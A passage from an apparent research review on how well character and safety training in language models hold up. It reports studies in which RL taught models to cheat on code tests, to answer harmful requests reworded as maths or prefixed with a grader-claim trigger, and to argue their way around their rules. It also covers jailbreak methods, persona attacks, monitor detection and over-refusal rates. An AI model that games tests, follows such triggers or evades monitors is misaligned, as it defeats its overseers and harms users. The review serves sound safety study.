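Other reports are more encouraging. Kutasov and colleagues found that gains from constitutional documents persisted through later RL for harmlessness. According to Khursheed and colleagues, Schoen and colleagues found in 2025 that training against scheming, which targets covert actions such as secretly breaking rules or underperforming on purpose, weakened only slightly under further RL for capabilities. The later RL did not reward the opposite of what the model had learned in either case, which Khursheed and colleagues think may be why the training lasted.

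### A small share of conflicting examples

Real training data is rarely all neutral. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) measured how much conflicting data it takes to override values learned from documents. In their invented world, an AI clerk assigns trading voyages to crews. A charter tells the clerk to choose crews based on their qualifications and a fair rotation, while a clerk who cared only about money would pick the cheapest crew. They midtrained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model of about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments.

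When the charter and the lowest price pointed to the same crew in every training example, the model followed the charter in 90% of new cases where the two conflicted. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones in which the clerk chose the cheaper crew against the charter, the model followed the charter in 13% of those cases.

The effect of that 2% is less surprising given that the other 98% of examples fitted both motives, so they gave the model no reason to prefer either. All 164 examples that distinguished the motives favoured profit, and together they had more influence than a very large number of documents. It would be useful to know how many demonstrations favouring the charter would have offset them. A mixture with 10% of examples for each motive still weakened the midtrained preference. Most of these results come from a single run.

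In ordinary conversation, the model trained on the conflicting examples seemed unchanged. It knew the charter as well as before and endorsed it about as often. But its decisions had almost completely reversed, so an interview would have wrongly suggested that its values were fully intact.

The kind of later training also mattered. The researchers trained a smaller model, Gemma 4 26B, only on examples that fitted both motives. Compared with a control midtrained on unrelated text, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after SFT and by 8 points after RL without written reasoning. When the model could reason first, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheaper crew.

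### Rewarding harmful answers

Khursheed and colleagues went further and rewarded their character-trained versions of gpt-oss-20b for breaking the constitution. In the first of two experiments, they gave the models harmful requests both as written and reworded as mathematics problems with variables and constraints. RL rewarded the models for fully answering the mathematical version and penalised them for fully answering the plain one. They tested the models on 313 new harmful requests, also reworded as mathematics.

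In some runs, they also used the constitution to grade answers to every prompt except the harmful mathematical ones, so the model was still rewarded for good character on those other prompts. The table shows the share of mathematical requests that received a seriously harmful answer.

| Stage | Original gpt-oss-20b | Character-trained versions |
|---|---|---|
| Before this RL | 8% | 1.4% or less |
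| After 60 steps | 82% | 60% |
| After 120 steps | 92% | 85–91% |
| After 60 steps, constitution still rewarded | 67% | 16–32% |
| After 120 steps, constitution still rewarded | not tested | 57–73% |

Character training slowed the change but did not prevent it. Continuing to reward adherence to the constitution slowed it further, but the model still gave harmful answers to most of the requests in the end.

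The delay was about as long without the rule against harm. After 60 steps, a model whose constitution omitted the rule gave harmful answers 59% of the time, compared with 55% to 64% for the models whose constitutions included it. The delay may have occurred because the character-trained models rarely gave harmful answers at the start, and RL can only reinforce answers that a model sometimes gives. Before RL, the original model gave harmful answers to 8% of the requests, while the character-trained models, including the one without the rule, did so for less than 1%.

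A rough calculation suggests that the character-trained models' lower starting rate of harmful answers could explain the whole delay. Over 60 steps of RL, the original model's rate rose from 8% to 82%, which multiplies the odds of a harmful answer by about 50. The character-trained models' rate rose from 1.4% to 60%, which multiplies the odds by about 100. By this measure, RL moved the character-trained models further, even though they ended at a lower rate. This is only an indication, because RL does not multiply the odds by a constant factor per step, but it does mean that a delay is not by itself evidence that character resists change.

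The new behaviour was also narrow. The models still refused the plain versions of the requests, so a test using only ordinary wording would have found no damage. In a separate run, the original gpt-oss-20b learned to respond to an arbitrary signal, an opening paragraph in which the user claims to be one of its graders. By the end, it answered 96% of harmful requests that opened with this paragraph and under 1% of those that did not.

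Character training's small advantage on harmful mathematical requests also washed out when the researchers repeated the RL as a control, with harmless requests in place of the harmful ones. The character-trained models' rate of harmful answers to mathematical requests rose to roughly the original model's starting rate of 8%, even though this training never rewarded a harmful answer.

### What a delay means for each measure

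We can apply the durability measures defined earlier to these results, taking 1% and 88% as the character-trained models' first and last rates and drawing straight lines between the measurements.

Budget to failure, the number of training steps before a model fails, is the most direct measure of a delay. If failure means harmful answers to half the requests, the original model fails after about 34 steps and the character-trained models after about 50. If it means harmful answers to 80% of requests, the original model fails after about 58 steps and the character-trained models after about 103. Character training therefore increases the budget by a factor of about 1.5 to 1.8. This is weak resistance, because the models still fail with enough training.

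The area under the curve is also larger for the character-trained models, which gave safe answers 48% of the time on average over the 120 steps, compared with 34% for the original. If training had continued to 600 steps with both rates unchanged after step 120, the averages would have been about 19% and 13%, because a temporary delay has less effect on the average over a longer run.

Retention and half-life are of little use here because the original model was already safe on 92% of these requests, and character training added only seven percentage points. With the floor fixed at 92%, retention after 60 steps is about −7, and the half-life is about four steps. If the floor moves with the original model as it goes through the same RL, retention rises to about 3 after 60 steps, because the gap between the models has widened. It is still above one half after 120 steps, so the half-life is more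 than 120. For a safety gain this small, a study should report the two curves and leave retention out.

The usefulness of the delay depends on who runs the training. Someone who wants a harmful model can train for another hour, but a company that has set a bad reward by mistake may notice the problem in the extra time if it tests the model often enough and with the right requests.

### Arguing around the rules

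The character-trained models retained knowledge of their constitution. By step 120, 92% of their harmful answers followed reasoning that the rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the original model after the same RL. One model reasoned that a homemade blade was "just a small weapon". Another, asked how to use stolen credit card details, reasoned that the crime was not violent. Khursheed and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, which means arguing for a conclusion the model is already inclined to reach. The original model more often treated the request as an ordinary optimisation problem and gave no justification.

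Part of this difference may come from how the models learned their character. Their SFT examples included reasoning about which rules applied to a question, so they had practised bringing up the rules. The reward in the later RL was based only on the final answer, so a model could keep the habit of consulting its constitution and still earn the reward if that answer was right.

Putting the constitution back into the model's instructions, or starting its reasoning with a sentence about checking the constitution, usually reduced harmful answers, but most of the effect of the RL remained. Like the clerk that quoted its charter and chose the cheaper crew, the model still knew the rules after it had become less likely to follow them.

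One advantage for developers is that a monitor reading the model's reasoning during training could flag arguments that a rule doesn't apply.

### Rewarding cheating on code

In their second experiment, Khursheed and colleagues trained the models on coding tasks that could be passed by cheating, then tested them on programming problems whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. On one set of these problems, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. Two character-trained versions also clearly learned to cheat, reaching 52% and 13%, but repeated runs of the same model varied so much that this difference may be chance.

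The models cheated on the code just as often when training also rewarded answers that followed the constitution. About a quarter of the training text consisted of questions graded against the constitution, including questions about gaming a metric. These questions were single-turn conversations, while the cheating took place over many turns with tools. Good answers in chat evidently did not carry over to the coding tasks.

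On one of the two sets of problems, all three AI monitors also caught a smaller share of the character-trained models' cheating. On the 70 problems where every model cheated, however, the monitors did about equally well on all the models. The character-trained models had apparently cheated on problems where cheating is harder to see, rather than become better at hiding it. Khursheed and colleagues also cite an experiment by Colognese and Ward in which models with an anti-cheating character learned to cheat anyway. Those models showed more motivated reasoning and did more cheating that their reasoning did not mention.

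### What survived

Some of the trained character lasted outside the tasks that RL rewarded. After learning to cheat on code, the character-trained models still cheated about half as often as the original model on written tasks with an obvious loophole, such as a thank-you note scored by counting words like "grateful". After RL on harmful requests, the original model lied more often under pressure, while the character-trained models barely changed. Jagadeesh and colleagues also report good conduct that persists under pressure, though they did not test it against training that rewards bad conduct.

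RL on harmful requests also affected behavior in another setting, making every model more likely to take harmful actions as an email agent. With harmless prompts instead, the rate was 6 to 11 points lower, so the reward for harmful answers caused much of the rise. Severe emergent misalignment stayed at or below 0.5% throughout.

Of the two artificial preferences in the constitution, the one for certain cheeses mostly survived. After the RL with only harmless prompts, the models still chose the listed cheese at least 90% of the time. In the same runs, their preference for American companies fell to between 19% and 89%, depending on the model and the reward.

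This is some evidence against the argument that breadth protects a trait. The cheese preference, an arbitrary list, lasted better than favouring America, which is a broad value with consequences in many fields. One version of the constitution even derived all the other rules from it. A reward for helpful answers may discourage national bias in business advice without affecting the cheese preference, but nobody has tested this. A single figure for the durability of a model's character would hide the difference between the two traits.

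### Constitutions with and without reasons

Many developers expect values to last longer when the model understands the reasons for them. Khursheed and colleagues tested this with three versions of their constitution. One gave only the rules, one said the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and one justified them by America's interests. The models learned these differences and explained their choices accordingly when asked. But after opposing RL, they gave harmful answers at similar rates and argued around the rules about equally often. The version with assigned rules held up better in the variant of the experiment that used the constitution to grade only the plain requests, but not consistently in the others.

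Li and colleagues had found that giving a model the reasons for its rules clearly helped. They measured policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify harm, much as Khursheed and colleagues' models did. In Qwen2.5-32B, explaining the values behind the rules reduced misuse from 20% to 2%, while adding more detailed rules reduced it to 12%.

The two findings are compatible. Li and colleagues tested their models before any later training could reward a convenient reading of the rules. Reasons may help a model interpret its rules correctly in a new situation and still give little protection once RL rewards the wrong interpretation. The reasons also differed in quality. An appeal to national advantage is an odd reason to refuse to help with a murder, and a constitution that explained the harm to the victim might have done better. Khursheed and colleagues trained only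 one model on each constitution, all from the same 20-billion-parameter starting point, so they could have missed a modest benefit from reasons.

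## Attack success rates under jailbreak prompts

Researchers usually measure a model's resistance to jailbreaks by its attack success rate (ASR). With n harmful requests and up to k attempts at each one,

ASR(k) = (number of requests with at least one harmful answer in k attempts) / n

The attack success rate is the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeds, not the share of attempts that succeed. A request that succeeds on the 100th attempt therefore counts as much as one that succeeds on the first. The rate also depends on which requests and attacks the researchers use, who or what judges the answers, how harmful an answer must be to count as a success, and how many attempts the attacker gets.

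### The choices behind a rate

Some sets of "harmful" requests contain questions that a sensible model should answer. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined 160 requests from a large jailbreak study, which had reported ASRs of 0.31 for Llama 2 7B and 0.52 for Vicuna 7B without any jailbreak. One request asked how adult content creators manage their online presence. Of the ten requests about political activities, the researchers judged only one to be a clear violation of OpenAI's policy. On requests like these, a model that uses judgment and answers would look less safe than one that refuses anything to do with sex or politics.

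The choice of attacks matters because models have different weaknesses. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, 2026) tried eight attacks on three open models, using the same 50 requests. By the StrongREJECT measure of harmfulness, rewording the request persuasively worked on all 50 requests against Vicuna but on 11 against Llama 2, while wrapping the request in layers of science fiction worked on 15 against Llama 2. A test of character training should include persuasion, since Askell and colleagues concede that an attacker can argue with a model that weighs reasons.

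The threshold for harm can be a number. The StrongREJECT instructions ask a judge whether the answer is a refusal, how specific it is (s, from 1 to 5) and how convincing it is (c, from 1 to 5). The score is

(1 − r)(s + c − 2) / 8

where r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. Nguyen and colleagues count scores above 0.5 as successes. An answer with 3 on both scales scores exactly 0.5 and doesn't count, while one with a 4 and a 3 does. A model that gives vague harmful answers could therefore have a low ASR at this threshold and a high one at 0.4.

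### Repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Independence between attempts is a reasonable assumption when an attacker keeps sending the same prompt and the model picks its words partly at random. The assumption fails if the model always picks the most likely word, because every attempt then gets the same answer. It also fails if the attacker learns from each refusal and improves the prompt.

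Even when attempts are independent, p usually differs between requests, and an average doesn't show this. Suppose model A gives a harmful answer 1% of the time on every request, while model B does so 20% of the time on 5% of requests and never on the rest. Both have an ASR of 1% for a single attempt.

| Attempts at each request | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 4.5% |
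| 100 | 63.4% | 5.0% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 5.0% |

With B's average p of 1%, the formula gives an ASR of 63% after 100 attempts, when the true ASR is 5%. Using an average p in the formula overestimates ASR unless every request is equally vulnerable.

A is much easier to attack for someone who can automate thousands of attempts, but B is easier to exploit repeatedly on the requests where it is weak. *The Great Pretender* (2026) describes a stricter measure that counts a request only if all k attempts succeed. With two attempts, the success rate on this measure is 0.01% for A and 0.2% for B.

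Real models can move from one pattern towards the other. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 49 answers to each of 100 harmful requests from two Llama 2 chat models, varying how randomly the models chose words. The ASR for a single attempt stayed near 0.2 except at the highest randomness settings, but the ASR over 49 attempts rose with randomness. More randomness made many requests less likely to succeed on a single attempt but raised others from almost zero to a small probability. The average hardly changed, but the successes were spread over more requests, as in model A.

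Nguyen and colleagues found a similar effect without any jailbreak. When they sent Llama 2 each of their 50 requests once, none succeeded. When they sent each one 100 times at an ordinary level of randomness, half got at least one answer that counted as harmful under the StrongREJECT instructions. An informal manual check gave about 42%. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that a model will keep refusing.

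Comparing two models or two attacks fairly requires giving each the same number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a study that reported an ASR of 0.89 for its own method and 0.31 for a rival, because its own method had 392 attempts at each request and the rival had one. With 392 independent attempts, an attack that works 1% of the time on a given request has a 98% probability of working at least once.

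Testing only one number of attempts can also hide a change in the ranking. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. The one that made random changes to the text did worse on the first attempt but was ahead by the fifteenth. To avoid running thousands of attempts, they estimate how p varies across requests by fitting a beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities between 0 and 1. For large k, this gives

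ASR(k) ≈ 1 − C k^(−a)

where C and a depend on the fitted curve. When many requests have a p close to zero, a is small and the ASR rises slowly. From 100 attempts per request, their method predicted the ASR at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. The formula always approaches 100% eventually, however, because a beta distribution leaves no requests with a p of exactly zero. It would be wrong in the long run for a model like B. For studies of durability, the whole curve of ASR against attempts is more useful than a single forecast.

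### Judges and unusual refusals

Phrase matching counts any answer without a stock refusal as harmful, and it takes the least compute of the ways to judge answers. In one of their attacks, Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The average attack success rate was 96.0% by phrase matching and 2.7% when a language model applied the StrongREJECT instructions. They read 50 of Vicuna's answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Phrase matching counts such answers as harmful because they contain no refusal, but they don't help an attacker.

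Phrase matching can also miss refusals in a character's own voice. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, give the example of a warm model that answered a question about torture with "I'm really sorry, but I'm not quite sure what you mean". A search for the exact phrase "I'm sorry" would miss it. This could make a character-trained model look less safe than an equally safe refusal-trained one, because refusal training teaches the stock phrases.

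A language model used as a judge avoids this particular problem, but it may still judge one model more accurately than another. Let h be the true rate of harmful answers, T the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and E the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. For a single attempt, the expected result is

measured ASR = T h + E (1 − h)

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each give harmful answers half the time, and the judge classifies about 80% of each system's answers correctly, yet the measured ASRs are 60% and 46%. This happens if the judge catches 90% of the first system's harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of its safe ones, but catches 76% of the second system's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its safe ones. The judge's overall accuracy doesn't reveal this difference because it is about the same for both systems.

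They also cite a real case in which two judges, one based on rules and the other on GPT-4, often misclassified the distinctive style of safe answer given by Anthropic's Claude 2.1 as harmful compliance. The judges rarely made this mistake with other models. A study comparing refusal training with character training should therefore have people label a sample of answers from each model, and estimate T and E separately for each.

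False alarms inflate the ASR more as the number of attempts grows. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, a model that never gives a harmful answer will still appear to fail on about 63% of requests after 100 attempts. Llama 2's 100 repeated answers included incoherent text containing words from the request, and phrase matching gave an ASR of 100%.

### Over-refusal and capability

To separate good judgment from a general reluctance to answer, researchers also measure over-refusal, the rate at which a model refuses harmless requests. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* combines the two in a measure called J:

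J = refusal rate on harmful requests − refusal rate on harmless requests

Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct refused 95.5% of harmful requests and 19.8% of harmless ones, a difference (J) of 75.7 points. After ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics problems, the rates were 81.0% and 7.3%, and J was 73.7 points. Refusals of harmful requests fell by 14.5 points but J fell by only 2, so most of the change was a general drop in refusals. The ASR alone would make this look like a serious loss in the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

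J should appear beside the two refusal rates it is calculated from. A model that refuses 60% of harmful requests and no harmless ones has the same J as a model that refuses all harmful requests and 40% of harmless ones, but the first is far more useful to an attacker. Harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, make a more informative test than requests for a recipe, which almost any chat model will help with.

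Capability needs its own test too, as the loss of ability in models defended with TAR showed.

### Training on statements about personality

The closest thing to a comparison of character and refusal training under jailbreaks is a small experiment from May 2026. In *Latent Personality Alignment*, Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) applied latent adversarial training in two ways to the same Llama chat models. This training finds the change to a model's activations that most strongly pushes it towards a wrong answer, then trains the model to give the right answer anyway.

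In the refusal version, the model learned to refuse harmful requests from data that included 4,500 harmful examples and 150,000 harmless ones. The personality version used 66 statements. The model learned to agree with 45 desirable ones, such as "I choose words with care", and to disagree with 21 that expressed malice, sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. None of the 66 mentioned a harmful request. Training the personality version took 5 to 10 minutes, compared with 45 to 90 for the refusal version.

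The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) under six attacks from HarmBench, a standard set of jailbreak tests. GCG, AutoDAN and AutoPrompt search automatically for text that makes the model comply, while PAIR and TAP use another language model to rewrite the request.

| Attack | Llama 3: original | Llama 3: refusal | Llama 3: personality | Llama 2: original | Llama 2: refusal | Llama 2: personality |
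|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| GCG | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| AutoDAN | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| AutoPrompt | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| PAIR | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| TAP | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.20 |

On Llama 3, the personality statements lowered the average attack success rate from 21% to 2%, nearly as much as refusal training, which lowered it to 1%. On Llama 2, the personality statements lowered it only from 17% to 14%, while refusal training lowered it to below 1%.

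Refusal training made Llama 2 more resistant to jailbreaks but left it barely usable. The model's score on HarmBench's harmless prompts fell from 0.78 to 0.13, and its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 24% to 8%. With the personality statements, both scores stayed near their original levels, but the model gained little extra protection. Le and colleagues also trained a version with the personality settings turned up to favour safety. This cut GCG's success rate on Llama 2 to 0.16, but the score on harmless prompts fell to 0.60.

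On Llama 3, refusal training also reduced mathematics accuracy from 75% to 46%, while the personality version scored 74%. Le and colleagues put the personality version's worst loss of ability at 0.9%, but in their results its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell from 0.794 to 0.734. The refusal version scored 0.763.

To check whether the content of the statements mattered, the researchers reversed the training on Llama 3, so that the model agreed with the undesirable statements and disagreed with the desirable ones. This removed most of the benefit. TAP succeeded 38% of the time, more often than on the original model, and AutoDAN and AutoPrompt also did slightly better than on the original. PAIR was an exception, succeeding 3% of the time under both the normal and the reversed training.

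The reversed version is good evidence that content matters, but it is not a control with neutral content. Learning to agree with malicious statements could have made the model less safe, masking some protection that the adversarial training provided whatever the content. The PAIR result is weak evidence of such protection. Training on neutral statements, such as a preference for tea over coffee, would have been a cleaner test.

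The over-refusal results are a bigger problem for the claim that training in good traits produces good judgment. On a set of harmless prompts chosen to look harmful, the personality version refused 97.3% and the refusal version 99.6%. In the main tests, the personality versions gave harmful answers to 3% to 5% of direct harmful requests, so they refused at most 95% to 97%. On these two sets of prompts, J would be around zero. Le and colleagues give no figure for the original models on the harmless set, so some of the over-refusal may have been there already. Even so, refusing nearly all borderline questions is not evidence that a model can tell which ones are harmful.

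They also tested the personality version on harmful requests from six other collections. Its average failure rate was 2.6%, compared with 6.9% for the original Llama 3. They conclude that training on personality generalises better than training on specific behaviours, but this test can't support that comparison because it didn't include the refusal version. A July follow-up, *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues, 2026), presents the method as a replacement for explicit refusal training. The May results reasonably support that for Llama 3 but not for Llama 2.

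The experiment also only loosely resembles character training with a constitution. Training on 66 statements with fixed answers gives a model no practice in applying its traits in a conversation, and both versions started from chat models that could already refuse.

### Moral rewards and random rewards

*Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (Singh, September 2026) controls better for the amount of training, though it measures something other than ASR. Singh used RL to train Gemma-2-27B on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players do well by cooperating but each can gain in the short run by betraying the other. One version received a reward for moral actions in addition to the game's own payoffs. In another, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the model's moral reasoning from 0 to 4.

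Singh then gave the models 205 short stories with four possible actions each. In one, a shopkeeper must choose between a poor family with a sick child and an impatient wealthy customer. Each action had a score from 0 to 1 for harm, deception and similar faults, with lower scores more ethical. The attacks gave the models a new outlook rather than simply telling them to drop their persona. These outlooks included those of a ruthless pragmatist, an expert who calls morality a bias, and Lord Varys, a schemer from *Game of Thrones*.

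During training, a quarter of the games opened with a persona prompt of this kind. Two control models received random rewards between 0 and 4, one with the persona prompts and one without. The table gives averages over five training runs.

| Reward during training | Score before attack | Average rise under five attacks | Rise under Lord Varys |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.060 | 0.175 | 0.220 |
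| Random, with persona prompts | 0.062 | 0.168 | 0.220 |
| Random, without persona prompts | 0.058 | 0.177 | 0.227 |
| Moral actions | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.156 |
| Moral reasoning | 0.045 | 0.030 | 0.122 |

Random rewards gave essentially no protection, even though the models that received them trained for longer than the morally rewarded ones (127 games versus 95). Neither additional RL nor practice with hostile personas explains the result, so what the training rewarded must have mattered. The experiments on personas and bad advice lacked this kind of evidence.

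Random rewards are a fairly weak control because they don't push a model in any consistent direction. The randomly rewarded model's activations had a similarity of 0.98 to the original model's, where 1 means identical, compared with about 0.82 for the morally rewarded models. A stricter control would reward something consistent but unrelated to morality. An earlier round of the study, with 30 stories, came close to this by training a model on the game's payoffs alone. That model was about as vulnerable as the original, with an average rise of 0.153 compared with 0.162. Singh acknowledges that the study did not test a consistent non-moral reward from the same judge.

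The success of the reward for moral actions is puzzling because the model rarely earned it. Gemma already cooperated in more than 95% of rounds, so it received this reward in only 10 of 3,040 recorded responses. Singh suggests that rare rewards may still have nudged the training in a useful direction. Another study should repeat this result before anyone relies on it.

Lord Varys was the only one of the five attacks left out of training, and it was the most effective against the trained models. Training on the other four could explain part of this difference, but in the earlier round, models without that training were about as robust, and Varys was again the most effective attack. A nameless fictional villain had almost no effect on the trained models, while Cersei, from the same series as Varys, worked nearly as well as he did. A famous name may evoke a fuller persona from pretraining. These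 results give some support to the argument that an attacker can defeat good character by swapping in another character, although the swap only partly succeeded at this model size. On a smaller 9-billion-parameter Gemma, Varys overcame the moral training completely.

Another experiment in the study fits the single-persona argument. Singh took one direction from the activations of the model trained on moral reasoning and added it to the original model at a single layer. This reproduced 83% of the training's average benefit, but only 29% of its benefit against Varys. If most of the protection lies along one direction, an attacker with access to the weights might be able to remove it as easily as a refusal direction, though Singh did not test this.

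The training made the model harder to corrupt, but it also lowered accuracy on a benchmark of simple moral judgments from 78% to about 67%. The drop came from different answers, not badly formatted ones. The stories also contained no requests for dangerous help, so a model could choose well in all of them and still write malware for anyone who asked.

### Warmth and agreeableness

Training a model to have a pleasant character does not necessarily make it safe. Cheung and Yang fine-tuned four open models on about 3,200 ordinary conversations in which GPT-4o had rewritten the assistant's answers to sound like a close and supportive friend. In June 2026 they reported how often these models complied with 300 harmful requests. They also tried a more careful version, in which GPT-4o made the users blunt and sceptical and the assistant warm but calming.

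| Model | Original | Ordinary warmth | Warmth towards blunt users |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 38% | 52% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40% | 49% | 41% |
| Mistral-7B | 61% | 36% | 27% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | 56% | 28% |

Ordinary warmth made two models less safe and two safer. The two that became less safe had the lowest attack success rates to begin with. Llama started at 96%, with almost no safety training to lose, and nearly any polite conversation might have improved it. This is one reason to start a comparison from models that refuse equally often.

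The effect also depended on the training data. Training on about 1,400 examples from a collection of empathetic conversations raised Qwen's rate from 40% to 75% and Mistral's from 60% to 88%. Training on warm answers to mental health questions also raised Qwen's rate, but it lowered SmolLM3's from 39% to 25%.

These figures come from searching responses for about 30 refusal phrases, so some responses counted as harmful could be warm refusals in unusual words. Others really were harmful. When asked for instructions on torture, one warm model listed methods and told the user, "I'm here for you every step of the way". The measurements also varied between experiments. The original Qwen scored 40% in two of them and 51% in the third, a bigger gap than the 9-point rise in the table. The earlier work that Cheung and Yang build on found that warm models made more factual errors and agreed more with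 users' mistaken beliefs, but refused plainly harmful requests about as often as before. The evidence shows that warmth can weaken refusals in some models, but doesn't establish that it generally does.

Cheung and Yang's explanation is that in ordinary friendly conversation, being warm nearly always goes along with doing what the other person wants, so a model trained on such examples may learn the two together. Training on examples with difficult users, where the assistant has to stay kind without simply agreeing, led to lower attack success rates than ordinary warmth training on all four models, though SmolLM3 and Qwen remained slightly less safe than the originals. Making only the users blunt and leaving the assistant's answers unchanged lowered the rates further on three of the four models, but the resulting models were no longer reliably warmer than the originals. This suggests that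 character training on a constitution's kind traits needs examples in which kindness means saying no.

Giving a model a conscientious persona can make it less safe, depending on the method. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, gave Llama-3.1-8B a highly conscientious and agreeable persona in two ways. When they described the persona in the prompt, 3.8% of the model's answers to harmful requests were unsafe. When they instead added directions for the same traits to its activations, matching the strength of the prompted persona on harmless prompts, 81.8% were unsafe. In Llama, the direction for conscientiousness pointed away from the one for refusal, so adding it also made the model less likely to refuse. When they added persona directions to Gemma-3-27B's activations, the choice of persona made almost no difference. The study didn't train any personas into the weights, so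 it is unclear whether character training would move Llama's activations in the same direction.

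## Consistency of character across contexts

A trained character can fade even when nobody attacks it, if the model is doing a kind of work that its training did not include. Consistency across contexts is how evenly the character shows in different settings, such as chat, long conversations and tasks that use software tools. Researchers use "consistency" for several different measurements. Suppose a developer trains a model to be warm and honest. Its style is consistent if it sounds as warm in an email as in a chat. Its stated values are consistent if it gives the same view of lying whenever someone asks. Its conduct is consistent if it doesn't lie, even midway through a task that a lie would make easier.

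A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. Conduct matters most for safety, but it is the hardest to measure because the researcher has to build a situation that tempts the model to behave badly. Measuring style takes only a sample of text, and the first robustness tests on openly available character-trained models measured style.

### Persona classifiers

Maiya and colleagues trained a small persona classifier to predict which persona wrote a piece of text. To do this, they fine-tuned ModernBERT, a language model suited to labelling text, on answers from all eleven of their personas. If the classifier can still identify a persona after the researchers change the setting, the persona's style has persisted.

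The score is called macro-F1. For one persona, precision P is the share of answers given that persona's label that really came from it, and recall R is the share of its answers that got the right label. Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

and macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over all the personas. Suppose the poetic model writes 100 answers, and the classifier labels 80 answers as poetic, 60 of them correctly. Precision is 0.75, recall is 0.60 and F1 is 0.67. Random guessing among eleven equally common personas scores about 0.09.

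The classifier has to assign each response to one of eleven personas and has no label for an ordinary assistant. When a model drops its persona, a wrong label lowers the precision of another persona. For example, if the classifier labels a plain answer from the remorseful model as nonchalant, the nonchalant persona's F1 falls even though the nonchalant model hasn't changed. The average is therefore more trustworthy than any single persona's score.

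### Telling a model to drop the role

In the first of two tests, the researchers gave each model 500 prompts, then repeated them with eight added instructions to stop acting, such as "respond in a natural, genuine way that feels true to your real identity". Personas created by describing them in the prompt often reverted to the usual helpful assistant. Personas created by adding directions to the activations held up well on Llama and Gemma but poorly on Qwen. The trained personas had the highest average scores.

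The effect of this instruction depends on where the model's character comes from. A model that is sarcastic because of its prompt can comply by dropping the sarcasm, but a model trained to be sarcastic has no role to drop, and a sarcastic answer may be the most natural one it can give. The test was meant to show whether training had changed the model's default behaviour, and it had. The result is weaker evidence of how the character would hold up against attackers, who are more likely to give the model a new persona, as Singh did with Lord Varys, than to ask it to be itself.

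A high score doesn't mean the writing is good either. With sarcasm added to its activations, Llama answered a question about vaccines with a rant in capital letters that soon stopped making sense. A classifier can easily recognise text like that. In pairwise comparisons, GLM 4.5 Air rated the character-trained model's answers more coherent than those of the model with altered activations in 78% to 94% of cases. But GLM 4.5 Air was also the teacher the trained models had learned to imitate, so its ratings may be biased towards them. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge this risk of circularity and recommend human raters.

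The second test put an out-of-character answer into the conversation. The original model, without character training, answered the user's first message. The user then wrote "Tell me more", and the trained model had to continue. The table gives the classifier's F1 for this second answer, for models trained only with the first stage (distillation from the teacher, using DPO) and for models trained with the full method.

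| Model | Distillation only | Full character training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

The second stage, in which the model trains on its own self-reflections and conversations, clearly helped, but the reason is less certain. That stage included many long conversations, so it may have taught the models to keep up a persona over several turns, regardless of what it taught them about themselves. It also gave them more training. The test itself was mild, since it disturbed the persona with only one ordinary answer. A harder version could add ordinary turns until the persona disappeared and count how many that took.

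### The same personas as email agents

A 2026 follow-up tested the released models outside chat. It covered ten of the eleven personas, leaving out the saboteur because its weights were not openly available. Each model received long instructions describing its tools and its job, then a task from a user. The model called tools and received simulated results until it sent an email, and the same kind of classifier then labelled the email's body.

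The fully trained models scored between 0.86 and 0.94 in ordinary chat, but only between 0.29 and 0.55 in the emails. Also in the emails, models with distillation alone scored 0.18 to 0.26, and models with no character training scored about 0.09, as expected from guessing. Measured above chance, the fully trained models kept roughly a quarter to three-fifths of their chat performance. Full character training still helped in the new setting, but much less than in chat, and the benefit varied widely across personas.

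The follow-up compares its chat scores of 0.94, 0.86 and 0.91 with the 0.95, 0.86 and 0.95 in the table above, and treats the match as a reproduction. But its chat models answered a single ordinary question with no out-of-character answer before it, which should be easier than the test in the table. The match suggests that the models and classifier were working properly, but it doesn't confirm the second-turn result. The difference between the tests doesn't affect the drop from chat to email, because both of those scores come from the follow-up.

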